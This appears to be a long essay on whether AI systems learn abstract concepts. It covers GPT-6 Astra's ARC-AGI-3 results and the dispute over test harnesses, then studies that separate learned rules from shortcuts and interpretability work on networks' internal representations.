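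ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives the most detail about how a successful model plays, reports that Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that it took 51.7% fewer actions than people on average. These comparisons add information because the score is capped and cannot show that a model is better than the human baseline. The comparison with the median also answers part of the complaint about the baseline, since the median is a more ordinary standard than the second best of ten.

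Astra wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. A hypothetical line of this shorthand is "R: push block if next cell empty, else stop". Unlike a list of past moves, such rules cover positions the player has not yet seen.

In 2019 Chollet expected that a program able to solve his puzzles would need a special language for describing rules, and that people would have to build core knowledge into it. Astra developed a shorthand in its notes while playing, which is evidence against his earlier view that deep learning could do little more than match new cases to similar old ones. But the notes are only text the model produced, so they don't settle how the network chose its moves.

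### What the harness contributes

A model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the software built around it. With a harness that researchers built by hand, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the researchers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In Chollet's terms, the skill on the first game came from the researchers' own knowledge of it. ARC Prize therefore excludes harnesses made for particular games from its official results.

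In July 2026, OpenAI complained that the official harness had the opposite fault and held back its model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

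OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from earlier moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI did not report separate results for the two settings, so the contribution of each is unknown.

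The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but these scores come from different sets of games. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% in ARC Prize's official results, so the public games seem easier.

ARC Prize first argued that a standard harness without any company's special settings makes comparisons fair. Chollet then ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark", but accepted general settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers could use. He conceded that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, but found it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and costs.

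By September ARC Prize was publishing results from two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. Astra's results depended heavily on which one it used:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $1,000) | Provider Adapter cost (nearest $1,000) |
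|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

In the Standard harness, more reasoning made the run cheaper because Astra finished the games in fewer actions and ARC Prize called the model less often. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning barely affected the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

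TNW also criticises news reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large gain in two months.

TNW's headline is exaggerated, though. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, unlike the hand-built harness that failed on an unfamiliar game. It lets the model keep what it has already worked out, as a person playing the game would. The adapter score is therefore fairer for comparing a model with people. The Standard score is more useful for comparing models from different companies, or for measuring how well a model performs with only its own notes. The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores shows that its notes left out much of what it needed.

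### What a perfect score leaves open

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize accepts the result but, as ASCII.jp reports, calls the test a limited evaluation in closed environments and says saturating it does not prove AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Matching people on a set of grid games meets that definition for only one narrow kind of skill.

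The foundation plans to raise its standard when machines meet it. It describes the purpose of the series as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and people, and it expects to need new versions as the gap changes. Critics could object to this, but it is consistent as long as each test counts as a necessary condition for AGI, which a system can meet without being generally intelligent. The foundation should then also give up any claims that the test was meant to support and no longer does.

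*ARC-AGI-3* makes one such claim, that AI reasoning is still limited to subjects where developers have supplied both knowledge and a way of checking answers. The foundation says human reasoning has no such limit. If Astra learned the games as newcomers do, the claim is wrong or at least too strong. If OpenAI trained it on thousands of similar games, the claim could still hold, because the games would then be one of those subjects. The foundation published 25 games, and a developer could have a model invent more, as the foundation suspects happened with the grid puzzles. The scores fit both explanations, but testing Astra on games with quite different mechanics could show which is right.

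The test also measures only part of Chollet's formula. It counts what a player does after the game begins, a rough measure of experience (E), but not the priors the player started with (P). In 2019 Chollet wrote that systems with more extensive priors than a test assumes should not be compared using that test. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text, including descriptions of video games, so by this rule the test shouldn't be used to compare them.

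A strict application would probably also exclude most adults, since many have played video games for years. Chollet's P counts only knowledge relevant to the task, so training a model on text about medicine or history would hardly affect P. Even so, a perfect score shows only that a trained model can learn a new game in few actions, not that it has learned efficiently over its whole history, which includes far more text than any person could read.

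Chollet left open in 2019 whether the score predicts anything outside the games, and the early evidence is mixed. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on a general index of AI benchmarks, three points below Claude Fable 5.2, although Fable had the lower score on ARC-AGI-3. On a separate index of programming ability, GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra. Some users complained that it interrupted long tasks with strange questions and repeated steps in loops. These complaints are anecdotal, and an OpenAI employee said that the company had changed the model between early testing and its release. But they concern long tasks, which the games don't test. Most games take a few minutes, and a player never has to remember what a game taught days earlier.

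## Telling a learned concept from a shortcut

A system can solve a puzzle using the intended rule or a shortcut, which is some other rule that happens to give the same answer. To tell which it used, researchers can change the puzzle's surface, as in a transfer test, or the range of values in it. They can also ask the system to state its rule and then use that rule in other ways.

### Matrix puzzles with unfamiliar values

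Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, wrote a program that generates puzzles like Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker chooses one of eight panels to complete a three-by-three grid. The program builds each puzzle from a relation, a type of object and an attribute. If it picks progression, shapes and colour, for example, the shade of the shapes rises steadily along the rows or columns. Because the researchers knew the rule behind every puzzle, they could keep particular rules or values out of the training set and test a network on them. These were some of the tests:

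| What changes | Training puzzles | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pictures | Any rule | Any rule |
| Values in between | Every other shade and size | The shades and sizes left out |
| Values beyond the range | The lower half of the shades and sizes | The upper half |
| The attribute | No rules about the colour of shapes | At least one rule about the colour of shapes |
| The combination | 360 pairs of rules | 40 other pairs |

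Suppose there are ten shades, numbered 1 to 10. A network trained on the lower half might be given a row with shades 1, 3 and 4 in training and a row with shades 6, 7 and 9 in the test. Anyone who had learned that the numbers go up along the row would find the new row no harder.

Ordinary image-recognition networks failed almost completely, even when only the pictures changed. They did little better than a network that Barrett and colleagues trained on the eight answers without the puzzle, to check whether the answers alone gave clues. A network the researchers designed to compare the panels in pairs did much better, and it could apply familiar relations in new combinations. But it failed on values outside its training range, so it had learned something narrower than "increasing".

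The network generalised markedly better when it also had to name the relation, object and attribute in each puzzle. Since the puzzles were the same, training on the right answers alone had not been enough for it to learn the general rule. The networks that learned SCAN commands but could not carry out longer ones had a similar weakness. But each of these networks trained on only one kind of puzzle or command, while a language model has trained on text about almost everything.

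### Altered alphabets and swapped symbols

If abc changes to abd, most people say that ijk should change to ijl, because the last letter moves on by one. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 was as accurate as people on letter-string analogies like this one. The model might have relied on its familiarity with the ordinary alphabet, so Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tried altered ones. If d and m trade places, for example, the alphabet begins a, b, c, m, e and later runs k, l, d, n. In that alphabet, if abc changes to abm, then jkl should change to jkd, but a solver that falls back on the usual alphabet will answer jkm.

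GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on variations that did not affect people's performance, as Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) recount in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Webb and colleagues replied that the altered alphabets also test counting, which language models were bad at, and that GPT-4 could solve the problems when it could write and run code. This is a reasonable defence, because the code still has to find the next letter in an unfamiliar order. The critics showed that the models' unaided performance was fragile, but not that GPT-4 lacked the concept of a successor.

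Beger and colleagues, including Mitchell, made a similar change when testing a more recent model, GPT-5.2. The digits that stand for colours in the text version of ARC-AGI are arbitrary, so they replaced 0 with an exclamation mark, 1 with a question mark and so on. GPT-5.2's score, averaged over two runs, fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

Beger and colleagues think the model adapted too closely to the usual digits when it was trained on ARC puzzles. But their test was preliminary and covered only one model, GPT-5.2, which may read rows of punctuation less accurately than rows of digits. With punctuation in place of digits, it still solved about four-fifths as many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so most of its success there did not depend on the digits.

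### Asking for the rule

The main experiment by Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles that each focus on one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with 30 test grids per concept. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had to produce the finished grid and state the rule in words. The researchers judged whether each rule captured the intended concept, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or did not fit them at all.

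In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule ranked the objects by size, broke ties using the digits that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. The rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the row. Claude's rule took the values that occurred least often and returned the second smallest. Its grid was correct, so a reader could not tell from the score alone that the rule ignored position.

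When the models received the puzzles as text, about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was 19% for Claude and 7% for people, who saw the puzzles as pictures. The table below covers all the puzzles, including those the models got wrong. The models could run Python code. For puzzles given as text, the shares of intended rules are calculated from the percentages that Beger and colleagues report.

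| | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | Not tested | Not tested | 73% | At least 54% |

With text, o3 produced far more correct grids than Claude, but the two models stated the intended rule equally often. With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, often because they misjudged the grid's size or put objects slightly out of place. Grid accuracy alone can therefore underestimate a model's grasp of a concept on images and overestimate it on text. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) had already found a gap between text and images, with a version of GPT-4 that could process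 images doing substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only version.

The 7% figure makes the comparison with people look more certain than it is. Another 19% of people's correct grids came with a rule that was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those people had used unintended rules, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. The researchers also had no rules from people who got the grid wrong. And people were never given the puzzles as digits, so we don't know whether they might have used the same numerical shortcuts. Beger and colleagues accept this, and say they are challenging the assumption that a high score on the digit version shows humanlike abstraction.

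The model might also have produced its stated rule separately from its answer. The researchers checked whether each grid, right or wrong, followed from the rule that came with it, and in text, 92% to 98% did. This makes the rules useful evidence of how the model reached its answer, though a different procedure could have led to the same grid. The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids, the rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. A model that states an unintended rule on one run may therefore still be able to find the intended one.

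### Ten grids for each rule

A shortcut that works on one grid will often fail on another, so testing the same rule on several grids is stricter. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles on the 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids. They tested only models with public weights, so the results do not cover the leading commercial systems. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

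If the model solved either every grid in a puzzle or none, depending on whether it had learned the rule, it would solve all ten in 63% of the puzzles. If each grid were an independent attempt with a 63% chance of success, it would solve all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. The real figure lies between these two. The model seems to have applied some rules reliably, but in 70% of the puzzles it got some grids right and others wrong.

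Careless slips could explain part of this, because one wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. A model that knew every rule but slipped on 5% of grids would complete all ten only 60% of the time. But slips alone would lower the figure to 23% only if the model got about 86% of individual grids right, and Qwen got 63%. Faulty puzzles are a less likely explanation. Mondorf and colleagues reviewed all the puzzles by hand, and in 69% of them at least one model could solve each of the ten grids.

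Qwen got 83% of the grids right for the concept "center", but 40% for "order", 36% for "same and different" and 33% for "count". The low-scoring concepts require comparing or counting objects. However, the format may have made counting harder, because the answer appears as coloured bars laid over the original grid.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network with 18 million parameters on the puzzles' examples alone. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58%, more than double Qwen's figure. The small network could therefore represent many of the rules but had lacked enough examples to rule out the alternatives. By Chollet's standard, needing eight times as many examples is a sign of low intelligence.

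### Correct definitions and wrong uses

Someone who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. It defines a keystone as a question or small set of questions that nobody who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly.

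For example, suppose people hold only three views of the haiku, that its lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables, that they have 5, 8 and 5, or that any three lines make a haiku. A 5-8-5 poem is a keystone, because only people with the correct view will reject it. A machine that checked only the middle line would also reject it, but would accept a 4-7-4 poem. The machine would pass a test that shows understanding in people, while having a misconception that no person has. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have impressed visitors to Crimea.

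Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The seven models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The models then had to classify examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They got about 28% of the classifications wrong, which the study reports as a 55% failure rate because it doubles the error rate so that guessing would count as 100%.

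In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then acknowledged that the word did not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers.

The weakest part of Mancoridis and colleagues' argument is that it treats a correct definition as a keystone, an answer from which successful use of the concept should follow. People also misapply rules they can state. A student may know that a haiku's middle line has seven syllables and still miscount them, or define the sunk cost fallacy and then miss it in a friend's story. A poet can write a bad rhyme and admit that it is bad. If this happens often, a definition isn't a keystone for people either, and failing to apply a concept one can define is not peculiar to machines. The argument therefore needs evidence that definitions are keystones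 for people. The results do show that these models' definitions were a poor guide to what the models could do.

### Five uses of one grid rule

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) applied this idea to rules that a model has to infer from a few examples. They took the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and also made 50 new ones, called P-ARC. Besides solving the ordinary test grid, a model had to use each rule in five ways:

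| Use | What the model has to do | Success on ARC-AGI-1 | Success on P-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program that carries out the rule on many new grids | 57–79% | 6–25% |
| Classification | Judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows the rule, with no mistakes | 42–84% | 14–36% |
| Generation | Invent a new pair of grids that follows the rule | 65–88% | 23–56% |
| Editing | Repair a pair that breaks the rule | 69–88% | 17–58% |
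| Inversion | Find a starting grid that would lead to a given result | 77–91% | 29–71% |

The ranges run from the weakest to the strongest of five models. Some uses are more demanding than others, since a program has to work on many grids and an inversion on only one.

Testing on ARC-AGI-1 required new examples of the old rules, and Moffitt (2025), in *ARC-GEN*, had written programs that produce them for all 400 puzzles. These examples stay close to the originals, so if a puzzle shows three pink rectangles, its new examples do too. An earlier generator also varied the number of rectangles and their colours. When Beger and colleagues tested the models' programs on the earlier generator's examples, accuracy fell to about 3%. This drop resembles the failure of Barrett and colleagues' network beyond its training range, but it is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because a few examples with three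 pink rectangles do not determine what should happen to five blue ones.

The next table shows how often each model succeeded at all five uses of the same rule. The column for independent successes gives the product of each model's five separate success rates on ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1: test grid | ARC-AGI-1: all five uses | If successes were independent | P-ARC: test grid | P-ARC: all five uses |
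|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 17% | 2% |

The ordinary test ranked the models misleadingly. Gemini and Claude scored within two points of each other on the test grid but were 21 points apart in how often they passed all five uses. Kimi scored lowest on the test grid, yet it passed all five uses nearly twice as often as MiniMax.

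P-ARC is harder for the models than ARC-AGI-1 because they had not trained on its puzzles and the puzzles are probably more difficult in themselves. Most of the models failed even the ordinary test grids more than half the time, so the demand for five uses cannot fully explain the scores of 1% to 8%.

### How much of the drop is arithmetic

A model that succeeds at each of five independent uses 90% of the time will succeed at all five only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. A model can therefore score much lower on a joint test than on a single one and still be good at every use. On ARC-AGI-1, all five models scored 7 to 19 points higher on the joint test than they would have if their successes were independent. Their successes clustered on the same puzzles, as would be expected if some rules are easier than others.

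To separate the effect of variety from the effect of more attempts, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five uses and tested each use ten more times. Trying five different uses once each exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for trying the same use five times. Both methods allow five chances to fail, so the difference of about five points comes from variety.

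The effect is small, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 10.5 points, and repetition alone would have produced most of the failures. It also depends heavily on generation, where GPT-5.4's results varied most between attempts. Without generation, the two figures are 15.0% and 14.4%. The experiment supports testing a rule in several ways, but it is weak evidence for inconsistency between uses beyond the variation between repeated attempts.

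Beger and colleagues also compared each model's program with its other answers. When the program was correct and the other answer was wrong, the two agreed 21% of the time on ARC-AGI-1. The researchers interpret this as models contradicting rules they had stated correctly, but a low figure is almost guaranteed because a fully correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer. The figure is above zero because a program counted as correct if it passed the puzzle's original examples and test, and some of those programs were wrong about other grids.

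The error rate on the other tasks when a model had a correct program is more informative than the 21% agreement figure. By the paper's counts for all five models, these errors occurred in 7% of individual classifications, 16% of generated pairs and 10% of inversions on ARC-AGI-1. On P-ARC the rates were 19%, 40% and 30%, though from far fewer cases. These failures are real, but much less frequent than a reader might expect from 21% agreement.

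Every request also began a new session, so the models could not see the programs they had written. They had to infer the rule again each time, and may sometimes have inferred a different one. In a further test, researchers could give a model its own correct program before asking it to use the rule in the other ways. If it still failed, the problem would be in applying the rule rather than in inferring it again.

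Some classifications counted as errors may be correct, because a pair of grids that breaks the intended rule might follow another rule that also fits the examples. The models had the most trouble with wrong grids made by people, and accepted between 47% and 71% of them on P-ARC.

The results probably understate what AI systems could do by the end of 2026. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort to save money, and removing Claude's reasoning budget lowered its score for all five uses on ARC-AGI-1 from 37.6% to 21.8%. The models are also older than the ones that saturated ARC-AGI-3. The human standard is uncertain too, because Beger and colleagues kept a P-ARC puzzle if at least one colleague who had not designed it could produce the correct test grid, and they did not measure how often people succeed at all five uses.

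## Looking inside networks for abstract representations

The rules a model states, like GPT-6 Astra's written shorthand, are only part of its output. Researchers can get more direct evidence of how a network reaches its answers by examining its activity, the numbers its units pass from layer to layer as it works on a problem.

Researchers first try to read a variable out of the network's activity. Suppose a network receives lists of left and right moves along a line, and they want to know whether it tracks the resulting position. They record its activity after many lists and look for a simple formula that turns the activity into the position. If the formula also works on new lists, the activity contains the position.

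The network may not use that information, though, so researchers also alter the activity. They change the part that represents position 2 so that it represents position 4, leave everything else alone, and check whether the network behaves as if it were at position 4. They need to predict a particular change because almost any large disturbance will make a network's answers worse.

### Adding on a circle

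Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer did addition modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

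The procedure is easier to see on an ordinary clock. Nine o'clock is at an angle of 270°, and five hours is a turn of 150°. The total is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or two o'clock. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine and combines them using two trigonometric identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 270° and 150°, the first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°.

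The network turns each number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. For every possible answer c, the network then calculates

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. But with k = 1, the answers on either side would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. The network avoids this problem by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

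Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the network's weights and activity. The formula requires ten quantities, a cosine and a sine of w(a + b) for each of five frequencies. They read all ten out of the network, and the formula explained 93% to 98% of the variance in each. Of the 512 units in the network's middle layer, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing their activity with the values from that single-frequency formula did not change the network's accuracy.

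Removing the five frequencies from the network's output reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others cut its error by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network had not memorised the sums, because memorised sums should be spread over all the frequencies and the network should still work without five of them.

The same method showed that the rule had developed well before the test scores improved. The network mostly memorised during the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, its answers to the training questions depended more and more on the five frequencies, but it still did poorly on new pairs. The remains of the memorised solution faded only after that, and the test score jumped. A transfer test halfway through would have missed a rule that was already partly built. The networks generalised only when trained with weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights towards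 zero, or a similar penalty. Weight decay favoured the rule because it needed smaller weights than the memorised answers did.

This abstraction is limited. The rule works for new pairs, but every number in those pairs had appeared in training and had its own learned place on the circles. The network could not have placed a 114th number, or added modulo 97 without more training.

More than one network design learns this procedure. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in a network that reads the numbers as images and draws the answer. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums.

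### Roles in place of words

Large language models are hard to analyze as a whole, so researchers usually look for one mechanism at a time. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied a simple relational task. The model sees two examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, then has to complete a third. The items are random tokens, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

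The researchers found three stages, each carried out by attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between tokens. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the items within each example and label the last one with its role, A or B. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the roles in the finished examples to predict which role comes next. In the later layers, retrieval heads find the item with that role in the unfinished example.

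To test the first two stages, the researchers used pairs of prompts like these:

| Prompt | Finished examples | Unfinished example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (ABA) | lamp river lamp, stone cup stone | door milk | door |
| Second (ABB) | river lamp lamp, cup stone stone | milk door | door |

The finished examples end in the same words in both prompts, and the correct answer is the same, so only the roles differ. The researchers copied the activity of particular heads from the second prompt into the first. If that activity represented the words, the model should still answer "door". If it represented the roles, the model should follow ABB and prefer "milk", the wrong answer to both prompts. Copying the activity shifted the model's preference towards "milk". For the retrieval heads, the researchers used two prompts with the same rule but with the last two words swapped, and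 the copied activity represented the word itself.

Yang and colleagues found further evidence by removing heads from Meta's Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which completed 95% of the patterns correctly. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero as they removed the most important heads of any one type. When they instead removed the least important heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to have the same effect.

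The first two kinds of head produced similar output whenever the role was the same, much as one would expect from Buckner's account of abstraction. But the output also kept some information about the particular word, so the roles were not perfectly abstract. The researchers suggest that this might explain why a model's reasoning can depend on what a problem is about, as people's reasoning does.

Tests of 13 models found the mechanism in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. In GPT-2, the oldest family, the first kind of head rarely appeared and the models did poorly on the task. This is good evidence that training on text can produce something like the symbols that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought necessary, without anyone building them in.

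Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on a similar task to find out when this happens. At the last word of an example, they subtracted the average activity for one role and added the average for the other. They counted how often the network switched to the answer the opposite rule would give. With a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules, networks scored well but switched only 5% of the time. With ten rules, they switched 95% of the time.

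In another experiment, each word kept the same role throughout training, so a network could succeed by learning which words were As and which were Bs. The networks still scored close to perfect on the ordinary test, but the flip rate fell almost to zero. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, networks with a small vocabulary failed, but those with a larger vocabulary did not.

Changing the network's design made much less difference. Three altered transformers had flip rates of about 90% to 100%, and even plain networks without attention heads showed the same signs of using roles. Li and Webb conclude that the mechanism comes from varied data rather than the transformer's design. Their networks also applied the rule without the second and third kinds of head that the large models use, so a network can succeed at this task without the whole three-stage mechanism.

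### Exchanging one concept for another

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), researchers at Anthropic looked for ordinary concepts inside the company's Claude models. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they found a pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. These patterns let them measure how strongly a concept was present, or swap one concept for another without changing the rest of the activity.

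In one test, researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the pattern for it appeared in the model's middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swapping patterns this way produced the expected answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

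The researchers also exchanged the answers directly, to check whether the pattern for "spider" simply contains some of the pattern for "8". If it did, the model would not need to reason from one to the other. Exchanging the animals took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the answers did, which supports the view that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to work out the number.

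A reusable concept should work in more than one kind of question. Replacing a model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. We would expect this in a systematic network, which would use the same representation in several different thoughts. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

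Most failures came where the original concept was only weakly present, and results were especially poor for numbers. The model may process small numbers in a different way, or the method may not find the right pattern for them. The basic method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could miss a relation that has no one-word name.

A model can use a concept to answer questions about a language without relying on it to write in that language. When asked to name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, a model answered García Márquez. After the researchers replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" inside the model, it answered Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Finding that a model uses a concept in one task therefore doesn't show that it uses the concept in every task where it is relevant.

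### Accurate orbits and the wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits had learned the underlying physics. They argued that if a network has learned how a system works, this should affect what it learns next from a small amount of new data, so they looked for this effect rather than for the physics in the network's activity.

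In one example of the test, the network is given lists of moves along a line. Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers randomly label each position 0 or 1, then train the network a little further on a few lists, each labelled according to its final position. If the network has learned to represent positions, it should give the same label to new lists that end in the same position. Over many random labellings, it should also often give different labels to lists that end in different positions.

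With five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 on the first requirement and 0.68 on the second, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions carry no information. It still predicted only legal moves in its original task. An older recurrent design scored 0.78 and 0.92, so the weakness does not affect all networks equally.

For the orbits, the researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. It predicted the planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.9999. They then trained it further on 100 small datasets whose answers depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine the motion in Newton's theory. The network often made similar predictions for very different physical states, and it often made different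 predictions when the states were similar.

The researchers also trained the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's predictions. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

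That comparison was not entirely fair, because the comparison model was given the planets' masses and the positions contained little information about them. In Newtonian gravity, a light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, and the simulated planets did not pull on one another. But this cannot explain the whole failure, because the positions do reveal the distance to the sun, and three of the five formulas left distance out.

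*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) says the reason for the failure remained unclear. A likely explanation is that the transformer could predict orbits without Newton's law. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits very accurately from ellipses before anyone knew about gravitational force, and a network can do much the same. The failure isn't a limit of neural networks in general, since Vafa and colleagues cite a network with a modified design that did recover the law from orbital data.

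A network trained on the board game Othello gave a similar result. After further training to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often produced boards that were wrong but allowed the same legal next moves as the real ones. It had learned enough about the position to do its original task, which was predicting moves.

This also helps explain why the language models did better on ABA and ABB. With random words, a model has to use the roles to complete the pattern, whereas the orbit network could predict positions without using forces. The orbit network's training data covered ten million solar systems but only one kind of problem. A network is more likely to learn an abstraction when its training includes problems it can't solve well without one.

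### From one abstraction to many

A successful intervention can show that a network has a particular abstraction and uses it in the cases tested, but not that the network generally forms abstractions for new problems. Yang and colleagues also found the three stages in letter-string and verbal analogies, though they note that different tasks may involve different heads. A model could have learned hundreds of such mechanisms separately, each from large amounts of suitable text, and still be unable to form a new one from three examples of an unfamiliar puzzle.

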